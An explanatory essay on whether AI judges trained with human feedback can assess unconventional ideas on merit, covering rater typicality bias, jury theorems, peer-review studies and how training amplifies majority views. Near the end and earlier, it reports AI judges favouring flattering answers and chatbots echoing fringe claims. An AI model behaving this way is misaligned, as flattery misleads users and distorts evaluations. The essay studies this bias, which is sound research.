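# Can an AI system judge unconventional ideas on their merits rather than by their agreement with prevailing opinion?

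## What does it mean to judge an idea on its merits, and why is it a bootstrapping problem?

Language models now grade a good deal of work that people used to grade. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) lists proposals to use them as scientific peer reviewers, markers of student assignments, content moderators and assessors of job applications. Models also score research hypotheses for plausibility, novelty and impact, according to the survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025). Developers train new models on such grades, so a grader's habits pass into later models. Models learn to grade mostly from human opinion, which is sometimes wrong. Can a model taught this way recognise a good idea that most people reject?

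Suppose a model has to grade two physics papers that both contradict a result found in every textbook. Both cite the relevant literature and derive their conclusions at length. One is right, and experiments will confirm it ten years later. The other divides by a quantity that can be zero, so its conclusion does not follow. If the model marks down both papers for contradicting the textbooks, it misjudges the first, and if it rewards both for boldness, it misjudges the second. Because both papers disagree with accepted opinion, the model can only tell them apart by something else, such as the faulty step.

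The consensus here means the view that most relevant people or experts hold at a given time. A non-consensus output is an answer, claim, proof, design or idea that departs from the consensus, whether it is right or wrong. Merit is what makes an output good regardless of who agrees with it, such as being true, working, or leading to further results. A judge is any person or model that scores or ranks outputs. Conformity is the part of a judge's score that depends on agreement with the consensus when merit is held fixed. For example, if a judge gives 8 to a proof that takes the usual route and 6 to an equally sound proof that takes a strange one, the two-point difference is conformity.

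There is not always a single right answer about an idea's merit. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* points out that legitimate viewpoints differ on what counts as a "novel" idea or a "strong" application. A model that applies such a word has to choose one meaning. The clearest cases are therefore those where merit depends on a fact, such as whether a theorem holds or a drug works.

A base model is a language model that developers have trained only to predict text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which the base version of Llama 3.1 405B continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with "George W. Bush", followed by unrelated text about gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, told Fortune (2025) that models try to predict "the most likely thing", which is seldom what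 one wants in discovery.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts such a model to produce outputs that people, or a reward model trained on their preferences, rate highly. To train the reward model, developers show people pairs of answers, record which one they prefer, and teach the model to predict the choice. Developers can also skip the reward model and instruct a language model to compare two answers and pick the better one.

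### The ability, and four things that resemble it

Among outputs that depart from the consensus, let h be the share of good ones that a judge accepts, and f the share of bad ones it accepts. The judge can assess unconventional ideas on their merits to the extent that h exceeds f. If its verdicts depend only on agreement with the consensus, h equals f, because all of these outputs disagree with it. This is true however accurate the judge is on ordinary questions.

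Producing varied ideas is a different skill from judging them. A model that writes a hundred different hypotheses is more likely to include a good one, but someone still has to find it.

Recognising novelty is also different from judging merit, since an idea can be new and false. It is also harder for models than one might expect. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) had domain experts and language models use the same rubric to compare research questions for non-obviousness on 50 randomly chosen samples. Experts agreed with each other 60% of the time and models with each other 52% of the time, but agreement between experts and models fell as low as 22%. The paper suggests that the models may have rewarded the language of research gaps while missing the deeper novelty. The 60% agreement among experts also shows that the human standard is loose.

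A contrarian judge gives an idea credit simply for disagreeing with prevailing opinion. The judge therefore accepts more of the good unconventional work (raising h) and more of the bad (raising f), but is no better at telling them apart.

Sycophancy, or flattery of the user, can also look like independence of mind when the user holds a fringe view. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) describes how easy it was to configure custom versions of ChatGPT around fringe claims about the fine-structure constant and the detection of gravitational waves. Such a chatbot readily contradicts mainstream physicists because someone gave it fringe documents, so its answers still follow opinion, but the opinion of fewer people.

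### The loop

The bootstrapping problem begins with the people who supply the labels. A rater sees two answers and marks the better one, but Lambert notes that the chosen answer is often better than the alternative without being correct. A rater who cannot check a claim has to rely on what they already believe or on how familiar the text feels, a tendency called typicality bias. Experts are in a similar position outside their own specialism. Scientists cannot personally test everything a claim depends on, as *Large language models eroding science understanding* observes, so they rely on provenance and reputation.

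The labels then train the judge. A standard reward model gives each answer a score r, and the probability it assigns to a rater choosing answer A over answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Suppose A states the accepted view and is wrong, B is right, and 80 of 100 raters choose A. The best fit gives A a 0.8 probability of being chosen, which puts its score above B's by ln 4, or about 1.39. The formula doesn't include truth, so a reward model that has learned its task perfectly will reproduce the raters' mistake in full. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, a survey that calls AI judges "preference-aligned evaluators", describes judges that developers train on collections of peer reviews. The same holds for these judges, because they learn how referees decide.

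The judge is then used to train a new model, which writes answers for the judge to score. Reinforcement learning makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Lambert reports that many developers now use a prompted language model to produce the preference data itself, so one model's judgments can become the labels for the next.

Testing a judge against human labels hides all this. Suppose a test set has 500 questions and the people who labelled it share a mistaken view on 10 of them. A judge that copies their opinion scores 100%, while one that is right on all 500 scores 98%. A developer choosing between the two by score would discard the more accurate judge.

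Current practice is to validate AI judges by checking whether they agree with human experts. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), for example, uses AI judges for three of its measurements, including whether a model's formula matches the published one. Five domain experts relabelled a sample of each judge's decisions without seeing the judge's label or which model had produced the answer. On all three measurements, the judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, and the paper cites this as support for using the judges at scale. That seems reasonable for matching formulas. But while the procedure can catch a judge that is noisy or eccentric, it cannot catch an error that all five experts share, because a judge with the same error would pass.

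In his 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model*, Wolf makes a related complaint about benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. He argues that they consist of hard questions with known answers, whereas a breakthrough needs a system that asks "What if everyone is wrong about this?" His complaint is broader than the loop, which does harm where the answer key is itself a record of opinion. A mathematics problem with a known answer usually has a proof behind that answer, and a solver who reaches it by an unpopular route still gets the mark. But Wolf is right that a test made only of settled questions will rarely include one where the textbook is wrong, and those are the questions on which deference and judgement give different answers.

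### An old problem in a new setting

Philosophers call this kind of circle the problem of the criterion, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* traces to Sextus Empiricus, the ancient sceptic. To pick out true beliefs, we need a good method, but to check that a method picks out true beliefs, we must already know which beliefs are true. Chisholm (1982), in *The Problem of the Criterion*, illustrates this with apples. We can sort good apples from bad because we already know how a good apple looks and tastes, but we have no equivalent knowledge of what marks a true belief.

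Chisholm saw three ways to respond. The sceptic concludes that neither question has an answer. The "methodist" begins with a criterion and sorts beliefs by it. The "particularist" begins with particular things people plainly know, such as "this is a hand", and works out criteria from those. Chisholm preferred particularism but conceded that all three responses assume what they need to prove.

Training a judge on labelled examples applies particularism, since developers take a set of verdicts as correct and let the model generalise from them. But the verdicts people are surest of are mostly the ones they agree on, so the examples fit two rules equally well, "accept what is good" and "accept what people accept". Developers can tell which rule the model has learned only from cases where the two conflict, and in those cases the majority's labels are wrong.

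A methodist would instead start from a rule, such as accepting only what a proof-checking program passes. This avoids relying on opinion, but it is open to Chisholm's objection to the empiricists, whose criterion rejected genuine knowledge along with error. The proof-checking rule would reject most of medicine and history, which has no formal proof.

The bootstrapping problem is milder for engineers than for philosophers. People building an AI judge can take some experimental results as given and some old disputes as settled, without first refuting scepticism about the external world. But they need a supply of cases in which the majority was wrong and something other than opinion has since shown it.

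### Why accuracy rewards deference

Even with such a supply, the usual way of scoring a judge works against the ability to judge ideas on their merits. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 non-consensus claims, 20 are right. The true rate varies by field, and nobody has measured it in general.

| Judge | Right claims accepted (of 20) | Wrong claims accepted (of 980) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 98% |
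| Accepts 70% of the right and 10% of the wrong | 14 | 98 | 89.6% |
| Accepts everything | 20 | 980 | 2% |

The judge in the middle row is the only one with any discernment, yet it is less accurate than the judge that rejects everything, which doesn't need to read the claims. The middle judge accepts 14 right claims and rejects 882 wrong ones, so its accuracy is (14 + 882) / 1,000. To overtake the judge that rejects everything, it would have to accept more right claims than wrong ones. With 14 right claims accepted, it could accept at most 13 of the 980 wrong ones, a false-acceptance rate of about 1.3%. In general, h must exceed f by a factor of more than 49, the ratio of wrong claims to right ones. Until someone builds a judge with that much discrimination, a developer who selects judges by accuracy will keep choosing the one that rejects everything and discarding the intermediate judges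 from which a better one might have come.

The middle judge's value depends on how accepted claims are used. It accepts 112 claims, 14 of them right, so a laboratory that follows up all of them does eight investigations for each success, instead of the fifty it would do without the judge. That is a large gain if investigations are cheap and a correct unconventional idea is valuable. But if accepting a claim means giving a patient an untested treatment, 98 wrong acceptances are intolerable, and rejecting everything may be the better policy.

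The same arithmetic explains why most people who compare themselves to Galileo are wrong. The Church banned Galileo's book in 1633 and sentenced him to house arrest for life, though he was right that the Earth moves. The magazine Palladium describes the "Galileo gambit", in which the proponent of a rejected claim treats scientific criticism as persecution, and persecution as evidence of being right. Vaccine sceptics and conspiracy theorists use it regularly. The magazine also grants that scientists have real grounds to fear premature dismissal, which helps make the gambit effective. But if critics scorn right and wrong unconventional claims about equally often, their scorn is not evidence either way, and a claim that began with a 2% chance of being right still has a 2% chance.

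The economist Robin Hanson argues in the blog post *Contrarian Excuses* that contrarian views are on average less accurate than standard ones, and that honest contrarians should admit it. He writes that outsiders should give most such views a lower probability than the standard view, though perhaps one high enough to justify a closer look. He also objects to contrarians claiming victory because they have written more than their critics. That excuse deserves particular suspicion now that a language model can write at length in support of any claim. Hanson asks instead for a strong outside indicator, a sign that is associated with contrarians being right more often than usual. In the example above, a sign that appeared in 70% of the right claims and 10% of the wrong ones would raise the chance that a claim is right from 2% to 12.5%.

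## When is agreement good evidence, and how well do human experts judge unconventional work?

Siding with the majority is often sensible, and in 1785 the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet published a theorem that helps explain why. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each member has the same chance of being right, which is greater than one half, and whether one member is right doesn't affect the chance that another is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains that the majority then becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

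In a group of 11 judges, the majority is right when at least six of them are:

P(majority right) = Σ C(11, k) p^k (1 − p)^(11−k), summed from k = 6 to k = 11,

where C(11, k) is the number of ways to pick k judges out of 11. If each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time, which is better than a single judge who is right 90% of the time. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time, and the group would do better to ask one member at random. And if ten judges copy the eleventh, the majority is right exactly as often as the eleventh judge is.

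Agreement can therefore be very strong evidence or hardly any. Suppose all 11 judges reject a claim, and each is right 70% of the time whether the claim is true or false. If they judged independently, this verdict is (0.7/0.3)^11, or about 11,000, times more likely when the claim is false than when it is true. If they all copied one source, it is only about 2.3 times more likely. The vote is 11 to 0 in both cases, so one has to find out how the judges reached their opinions. Similarly, 11 textbooks that give the same melting point for a metal are 11 pieces of evidence if each author measured it, but only one if they all took the figure from the same handbook.

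### Errors that judges share

Keeping judges apart doesn't make them independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who never speak to each other may still rely on the same evidence, methods and concepts. For example, a lying witness can mislead every member of a jury that votes by secret ballot.

If we look only at cases where these common influences are the same, the judges' remaining errors may be independent, as the theorem requires. But in some of those cases the shared evidence misleads. Each judge is then probably wrong more often than right, so the theorem's other condition fails.

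For example, suppose 11 judges share evidence that points to the right answer on 80% of questions and to a wrong answer on the other 20%. Each judge is right 80% of the time on the first kind of question and 30% of the time on the second. Within each kind, the judges err independently.

| Kind of question | Share of questions | One judge is right | Majority of 11 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence points the right way | 80% | 80% | 99% |
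| Evidence misleads | 20% | 30% | 8% |
| All questions | 100% | 70% | 81% |

Each judge is right 70% of the time overall, as before, but the majority is now right only 81% of the time. Adding judges doesn't help, because a very large group would be right on every question where the evidence is good and wrong on every question where it is misleading, so it would be right 80% of the time.

This is a good argument for deference. Someone who can't tell which kind of question they are facing should follow the majority, because 81% is better than 70%. But on the misleading questions, where the unconventional answer is correct, the majority does much worse than a single judge. To beat the majority, a judge needs to recognise these questions, for instance by noticing that every expert opinion rests on the same doubtful measurement. Similarly, hiring more raters of the same kind to label training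 data for AI judges makes the labels more reliable where the raters' shared beliefs are right, but more uniformly wrong where those beliefs are mistaken.

### How reviewers score novel proposals

Expert reviewers supply some of these labels, and they appear to give very novel work lower scores. The most careful test is in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016), which reports an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. The competition attracted 150 proposals for research on endocrine (hormone-related) disease. The team randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 accomplished medical researchers, which produced 2,130 pairs of reviewer and proposal. Reviewers rated each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10 without knowing who had written it or who else was reviewing it.

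To measure novelty, a trained librarian gave each proposal keywords, about 12 on average, from the standard list that medical libraries use. The team then ranked the proposals by the fraction of each one's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of life-science research.

The estimated score fell by 2.67 points (standard error 0.64) from the least to the most novel proposal, which is about the standard deviation of all the scores, 2.6. Among the less novel proposals, however, scores rose with novelty, and the most novel fifth accounted for most of the drop. Reviewers seem to have preferred moderately novel proposals.

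The experiment by Boudreau and colleagues cannot rule out that very novel research fails more often and that reviewers are therefore right to expect less of it. They randomised who reviewed each proposal but could not randomise how novel it was, so they controlled statistically for factors such as the proposal's topic and length and its author's publication record. They had these controls for only 689 of the reviewer-proposal pairs, all involving proposals from within the university. They argue that the controls leave little room for differences in quality unrelated to novelty, but concede that more novel proposals may have lower expected results.

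They also argue against the reply. If novel proposals varied more in true quality, as one would expect of risky research, accurate scores for them would vary more too, but the actual scores did not. This argument isn't decisive, because reviewers who can't foresee which risky projects will succeed may reasonably give them all similar, fairly low scores.

Even if the reply is correct, it doesn't show that the reviewers could judge unconventional ideas on their merits. A reviewer who gives every highly novel proposal a 4 may forecast their average quality well but can't tell the good ones from the bad, so h equals f for that reviewer in the notation of the previous section. Showing that h exceeds f would require a record of how the proposals turned out, including those that got low scores. Boudreau and colleagues designed their study to work without any measure of true quality.

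The experiment is more informative about motives. Boudreau and colleagues did not find that reviewers were hardest on novel proposals close to their own field, as would be expected if they were protecting their territory. Reviewers closer to a proposal's subject did give lower scores in general, with a difference of about one point between the closest and most distant reviewers. Because reviewers were randomly assigned, this effect is causal. The team attributes it to specialists seeing more of a proposal's flaws. It suggests that novel proposals get lower scores because experts misread unfamiliar ideas by applying knowledge that doesn't fit them.

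Averaging more reviews would not remove this kind of shared penalty. After the team allowed for differences between proposals and between reviewers, individual scores still had a standard deviation of 1.7 points. If the remaining errors are independent, averaging 14 reviews reduces that to about 0.45 points. But if all 14 reviewers take two points off for novelty, the average is also two points lower.

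### What happened to novel papers

Later citations give some idea of whether novel work really is worse. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017) followed 661,643 research papers from 2001 for 15 years. They counted a paper as novel if its reference list included two journals that no earlier paper since 1980 had cited together, and gave more weight to pairs from distant fields. Only 11% of papers had any new pair. They called the top 1% in each field "highly novel".

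One highly novel paper showed that valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, blocks the enzyme histone deacetylase. The discovery connected research on the drug with research on how cells switch genes on and off. It also suggested that the drug might treat cancer, which led to many further studies.

Highly novel papers had 57% higher odds than comparable papers of being among the most-cited 1% in their field, but also 15% higher odds of being in the least-cited tenth rather than the middle. If an ordinary paper has a 1% chance of reaching the top group, a highly novel one has about a 1.6% chance, so a judge that simply rewarded novelty would pick mostly papers that never became important.

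Recognition of highly novel papers also came late. When Wang and colleagues counted only the first one or two years of citations, these papers were less likely than others to be in the top 1%. From the fourth year, they were more likely to be. Most of the eventual advantage came from other disciplines, where their odds of reaching the top 1% were 95% higher. In their own field, they were less likely to be top-cited for the first seven years and never gained a clear advantage. This is a problem for anyone who collects labels soon after publication from specialists in a paper's own field, because those specialists were the slowest to recognise such papers.

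Wang and colleagues use this pattern to argue against the claim that novel work is simply worse. Low quality could explain why a paper got little attention at first, but not why it later became one of the most cited in its field. But I expect the argument to hold only for published papers. If referees accept only the best novel manuscripts, the published ones will do well even if novel submissions are worse on average. Citations also measure other scientists' interest, so they reflect later opinion and aren't an independent check on a paper's quality.

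The evidence about journals is less clear. Wang and colleagues report that highly novel papers appeared in journals whose Impact Factor, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles, was 17% lower than for comparable papers. This gap appears only after adjusting for differences such as field, and in the raw averages novel papers were in journals with higher Impact Factors. Wang and colleagues also note that scientists may not submit their novel papers to the leading journals. *The Right Job and the Job Right*, a 2019 working paper that also used the Web of Science database, found instead that novel papers tend to end up in top journals. Like Wang and colleagues, it also found that novel papers are more likely to become big hits, with odds about 50% higher.

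*Higher novelty longer handling process* (Information Matters, 2022) describes a study of about 700,000 publications in which more novel papers tended to take longer from submission to acceptance. The delay could come from resistance to new ideas or from referees taking proper care over unfamiliar methods.

All these studies measure novelty by unusual combinations of keywords or journals. But a paper can combine two fields for the first time without contradicting anyone in either, as the valproic acid paper may have done. The studies are therefore only indirect evidence of how reviewers treat a claim that most experts believe is false.

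### Papers that medical journals turned away

Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, traced what became of 1,008 manuscripts that three highly selective journals, *The Lancet*, *The BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine*, received in 2003 and 2004. They compared the citations of accepted papers with those of rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, as Bloom (2014) explains in *Peer review and gatekeeping*.

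On the whole, the editors and referees chose well. Manuscripts that editors rejected without review later received fewer citations than those they sent to referees. But the journals had rejected the 14 most-cited papers, one of them twice, according to a news report quoted in Legally Sociable's *Many top-cited papers initially rejected by good journals* (2014). Editors had rejected 12 of the 14 without review.

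This is weaker evidence against the editors than it seems, because these journals reject most of what they receive. If they had accepted 6% of manuscripts by lottery, they would have missed all 14 about 42% of the time (0.94^14). The result is therefore consistent with editors who have no special hostility to outstanding papers but little ability to spot them. The study also did not establish that the 14 papers were unconventional. A journal may reject a good conventional paper because the paper better suits specialist readers. Papers that were never published, which might include the most unorthodox, have no citations to compare.

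According to EASE's summary in *Peer review effectiveness* (2016), Siler and colleagues warn that methods which raise the average quality of published work may also increase the risk of rejecting unconventional or outstanding work. This trade-off would matter for any judge. A cautious editor, for example, can raise the average by rejecting every risky paper, including the few that would have been exceptional.

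Other studies support the view that reviewers have some ability to judge papers. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* (2018) found that previously rejected manuscripts received only 40.3% as many citations as the median paper in the journal that eventually published them. Because the comparison is within the same journal, that journal's lower prestige cannot explain the gap. Economists often post drafts before publication, so Card and DellaVigna could follow papers that journals had rejected. Clancy reports in *What does peer review know?* that, among these rejected papers, those with better referee scores later earned more citations.

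These are averages over all manuscripts, most of them presumably conventional. Referees could rank ordinary papers well and unorthodox ones no better than chance, and the averages would look much the same.

Referees also see only part of what scientists submit. The University of Vermont's *New study reveals editorial trends top science journals* reports that, in five years of data, editors rejected about 80% of submissions to *Science* and over 70% of those to *Science Advances* before peer review. Those manuscripts have no referee reports for a model to learn from.

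### Would a more varied pool of raters help?

If raters share an error, a developer can try to find other raters who don't. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) defend this idea using social epistemology, the study of how groups acquire knowledge. They draw on philosophers such as Helen Longino and Paul Feyerabend, who argued that people often notice the blind spots in one viewpoint only when they compare it with another. They give the example of primatology, where researchers used to explain social hierarchies mainly by what the males did, and the bias became apparent only when more women entered the field.

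The jury example above shows why this can work even if the newcomers are no more accurate than anyone else. Suppose five of the 11 judges have a different background and are misled by a different 20% of the questions. Every judge is still right 70% of the time, but the majority's accuracy rises from 8% to 58% on the questions that mislead the other six, and from 81% to 85% over all questions.

The benefit depends on the new raters making different mistakes, and a mix of nationalities or ages may not ensure that. For a disputed theorem, mathematicians from two schools of thought might help more. González Barman and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled which kinds of diversity matter, or whether raters should first have to meet some standard of competence. Their argument is philosophical, and they report no experiment showing that varied raters produce a better judge.

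Existing ways of choosing raters can also reduce the variety of their views. For InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, selected partly for their agreement on how to rank answers. This sensibly excludes careless raters, but it also excludes careful ones who see things differently. None of the contractors who replied to a voluntary survey had a doctorate, so probably few could assess a claim at the forefront of scientific research.

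Even a varied pool of raters can lose its advantage when developers combine the ratings. González Barman and colleagues warn against averaging disagreements into a "pseudo consensus". Suppose 100 raters share a mistaken belief and a developer replaces 30 of them with people who know better. The vote changes from 100–0 to 70–30, a useful sign that the question needs checking, but a standard reward model trained on those choices would still give the wrong answer the higher score. Some voting methods try to use such disagreement. The "surprisingly popular" rule, for example, picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

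## Why does training on human feedback reward conformity?

Every step of RLHF can favor conventional answers, from the raters' comparisons to the reward model and the training of the language model, even when no rater is mistaken about the question.

### Raters prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that typicality bias comes from ordinary reading habits that raters bring to comparing AI answers. They cite psychological findings that people come to like things they have encountered often and tend to find a statement more truthful when it is easy to read. People also examine information less critically when it fits what they already think.

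Raters' working conditions may make this worse. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters under time pressure may rely on superficial features, and that raters who are unsure but have to choose may give an answer that reflects no preference. Someone who has three minutes to compare a textbook explanation with an unfamiliar derivation is likely to be both hurried and unsure, and may choose the textbook explanation because it is familiar.

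To measure familiarity, Zhang and colleagues use a base model, which assigns a high probability to text that resembles its training data. They assume that the reward has two main parts:

reward = true utility + α × log(probability of the answer under the base model)

The reward also includes a noise term, but it is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it doesn't affect comparisons. α (alpha) is the strength of the bias. If α is zero, answers are ranked by utility alone. If α is positive, the more typical of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

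They tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a margin of about 0.07. When one answer was more typical by one standard deviation, the odds that raters would find it more helpful were between 1.42 and 1.47 to 1, a probability of about 59%. When they used all 28,283 pairs and controlled statistically for correctness, the estimates were lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

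The evidence that raters favour typical text is fairly strong, but it is less clear that they are wrong to do so. Of two equally correct answers, one can be better organised or more relevant, and that answer may also be more probable under a base model. HelpSteer's correctness scores are also human ratings, so the same bias may have affected them. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in four other preference datasets, where the preferred answer was the more probable one 54% to 62% of the time. But those comparisons didn't hold correctness fixed, and one of the datasets was labelled by GPT-4 rather than people.

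Some preference for probable text is also reasonable. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier work in which making a model's text more random increased incoherence more than novelty. A developer who tried to cancel typicality bias by rewarding improbable answers would therefore also reward some nonsense.

The base model's probability also reflects both how familiar the wording is and how familiar the opinion is. It may be high for a false claim that thousands of websites repeat and low for an orthodox result in unusual notation. Zhang and colleagues' α therefore measures conformity only approximately.

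### What training does with the bias

A language model trained only to maximise reward would end up giving the single highest-scoring answer every time. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that this would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model, or from a lightly trained version of it, and maximise

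average reward − β × KL(trained model, base model).

The KL divergence is the average of log(trained probability / base probability) over the answers that the trained model gives. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities differ more. The number β (beta) sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence, so a smaller β lets the trained model move further from the base model to increase its reward.

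At the best compromise, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't improve the total. This means that reward − β × log(trained probability / base probability) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging gives

trained probability ∝ base probability × e^(reward/β),

where ∝ means "proportional to". Zhang and colleagues then insert their formula for the reward. The typicality term becomes e^((α/β) × log(base probability)), which is just the base probability raised to the power α/β. The result is

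trained probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true utility/β).

For example, suppose the base model is four times as likely to give a conventional answer as a novel one, and α and β are both 0.5. The exponent is then 2, so if the answers have equal merit, the trained model gives the conventional one 4² = 16 times as often. Without typicality bias, the ratio would have stayed at 4 to 1. For the trained model to give both answers equally often, the novel answer's true utility must be about 1.39 units higher, compared with 0.69 without the bias. With an advantage of 0.69 units, two-thirds of unbiased raters would prefer the novel answer; with 1.39 units, 80% would.

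The table adds a smaller β. All the numbers are illustrative.

| α (typicality bias) | β (price of moving) | Conventional to novel, at equal merit | Extra utility the novel answer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 to 1 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 16 to 1 | 1.39 |
| 0 | 0.1 | 4 to 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 4,096 to 1 | 0.83 |

The last column is (α + β) × ln 4. A developer can lower β to shrink the part that comes from the base model's existing lean towards the conventional answer, but this doesn't change the α part, which comes from the raters. Lowering β therefore helps a novel answer that raters recognise as much better, but makes the model almost never give one that is only as good as the usual answer.

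Under the formula, typicality bias takes the same amount off two unconventional answers that are equally improbable, and the reward model still ranks them by true utility. The penalty does make it harder for any unconventional answer to beat a conventional one, so a judge with a fixed pass mark would accept fewer unconventional answers, both good and bad. But this assumes that the rest of the reward is true utility. If raters can't tell which of two strange derivations is sound, the utility term is also wrong, and removing the bias would not fix it.

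### How a majority becomes near-unanimity

Training can also suppress a minority answer that is no less typical than its rival. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that if a share p of raters prefers one of two answers, a fully trained model gives that answer with a probability proportional to

base probability × p^(1/β).

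Training on human feedback can amplify a majority preference. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the reward model learns to score A higher than B by ln 1.5. Training then multiplies the base model's odds of giving A rather than B by e^(ln 1.5/β), or 1.5^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the base model. If β is 0.1 and the base model has no preference between the two, the odds become 1.5^10, or about 58 to 1, so the trained model gives A about 98% of the time.

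| Raters who prefer A | Trained model gives A, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 60% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 99.9999% | almost 100% |

Slocum and colleagues report that developers usually choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1. The result also holds for direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. The formula describes the ideal end point of training, so a developer who stops early will get less extreme odds.

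The same arithmetic helps show how much the measured typicality bias matters. Zhang and colleagues found that raters favoured an answer one standard deviation more typical by odds of 1.42 to 1. With β at 0.1, training turns those odds into 1.42^10, or about 33 to 1, on top of any lead the answer already had in the base model. This calculation uses the odds rather than the HelpSteer estimate of 0.57 because they fitted that estimate to the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word), while the formula for the exponent uses the probability of the whole answer. A bias that is hard to notice in a single rater can therefore largely determine which of two equally good answers a trained model gives.

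Amplifying the majority view is sometimes useful. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed in 37% of cases in the dataset they trained on, and that much of this was probably random error. If 60% of raters choose the right answer and 40% are careless, a model that gives the right answer 98% of the time is more accurate than the raters. This is Condorcet's argument for majority decisions, and it fails under the same conditions. If the 60% share a mistake and the other 40% are right, training reduces the share of right answers from 40% to less than 2%.

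In a geometry example from Slocum and colleagues, 60% of the preferred solutions use classical constructions and 40% use coordinates, but one hard problem can be solved only with coordinates. A model that kept the 60/40 split would almost certainly try coordinates at least once in ten attempts. If training has cut the share of coordinate solutions to 1.7%, the chance falls to about 16%. The raters needn't have made any mistake, because classical constructions may be the better choice for most problems.

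In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show that training can cause the model to virtually ignore a minority preference, even with a perfect reward model. They call this extreme outcome preference collapse. In their first case, training has no penalty for diverging from the base model. If 51% of people prefer one answer, that answer has a slightly higher reward, so the model earns the most reward by giving it every time.

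The usual penalty prevents this but brings in the base model's own preferences. When β is 1, the trained model's odds are the raters' odds multiplied by the base model's odds. If the base model favours answer A by 99 to 1 but 60% of raters prefer B, the trained model's odds are 99 × (40/60), or 66 to 1 in favour of A. This collapse comes from the base model's lopsided odds rather than from the raters' votes. Xiao and colleagues generated pairs of answers with two small models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and found that lopsided odds were common. They suspect that differences in length are partly responsible, since the probability of a text shrinks with every added word.

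With a KL penalty, the collapse is in theory never complete. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that any answer the base model could give keeps a probability above zero. But a user who asks a question a few times will almost certainly not see an answer with a one-in-a-million chance.

Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty into two parts, so that a developer can encourage variety without changing how closely the model follows the base model. Xiao and colleagues propose replacing it with a term meant to make the model's answers match the proportions in the reward model. Their version reduced the mismatch by 29% on Llama-2-7B and 41% on OPT-1.3B. Slocum and colleagues found that making answers fully proportional lowered text quality, and that a setting between the two extremes worked best.

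Giving each answer in proportion to the share of raters who hold it is appealing where people legitimately differ, as on the best way to reduce inequality. It is less helpful on factual questions. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time because 40% of raters believe it, its answers still reflect opinion, though they include minority views as well as the majority's.

Training can also narrow a model's answers without drawing on human opinion. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses training with a reward that records only whether an answer is valid. Ideally, the trained model would keep all the base model's variety among valid answers. The paper predicts qualitatively that if the model can't represent that ideal exactly, a small β will push it towards greater validity, even if it loses much of that variety. So a model that always gives the same kind of answer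 has not necessarily learned to defer to people.

### Preferences that reward models add

Besides learning their raters' preferences, actual reward models pick up preferences that people don't share. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features of AI writing: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For each feature, the team took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite answers to show more of that feature while changing as little else as possible. Three people compared each pair, and their majority vote served as the human verdict. The team then compared these verdicts with those of four reward models and three general-purpose models acting as judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

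On average, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs. The reward models did worst on jargon and vagueness, where they disagreed more than half the time. The general-purpose judges chose the flattering answer in about 75% to 85% of cases, while people chose it about half the time. A strong preference isn't always an error. The reward models preferred lists in 89.5% of cases, but people liked lists nearly as much, so the models disagreed with them only about 15% of the time.

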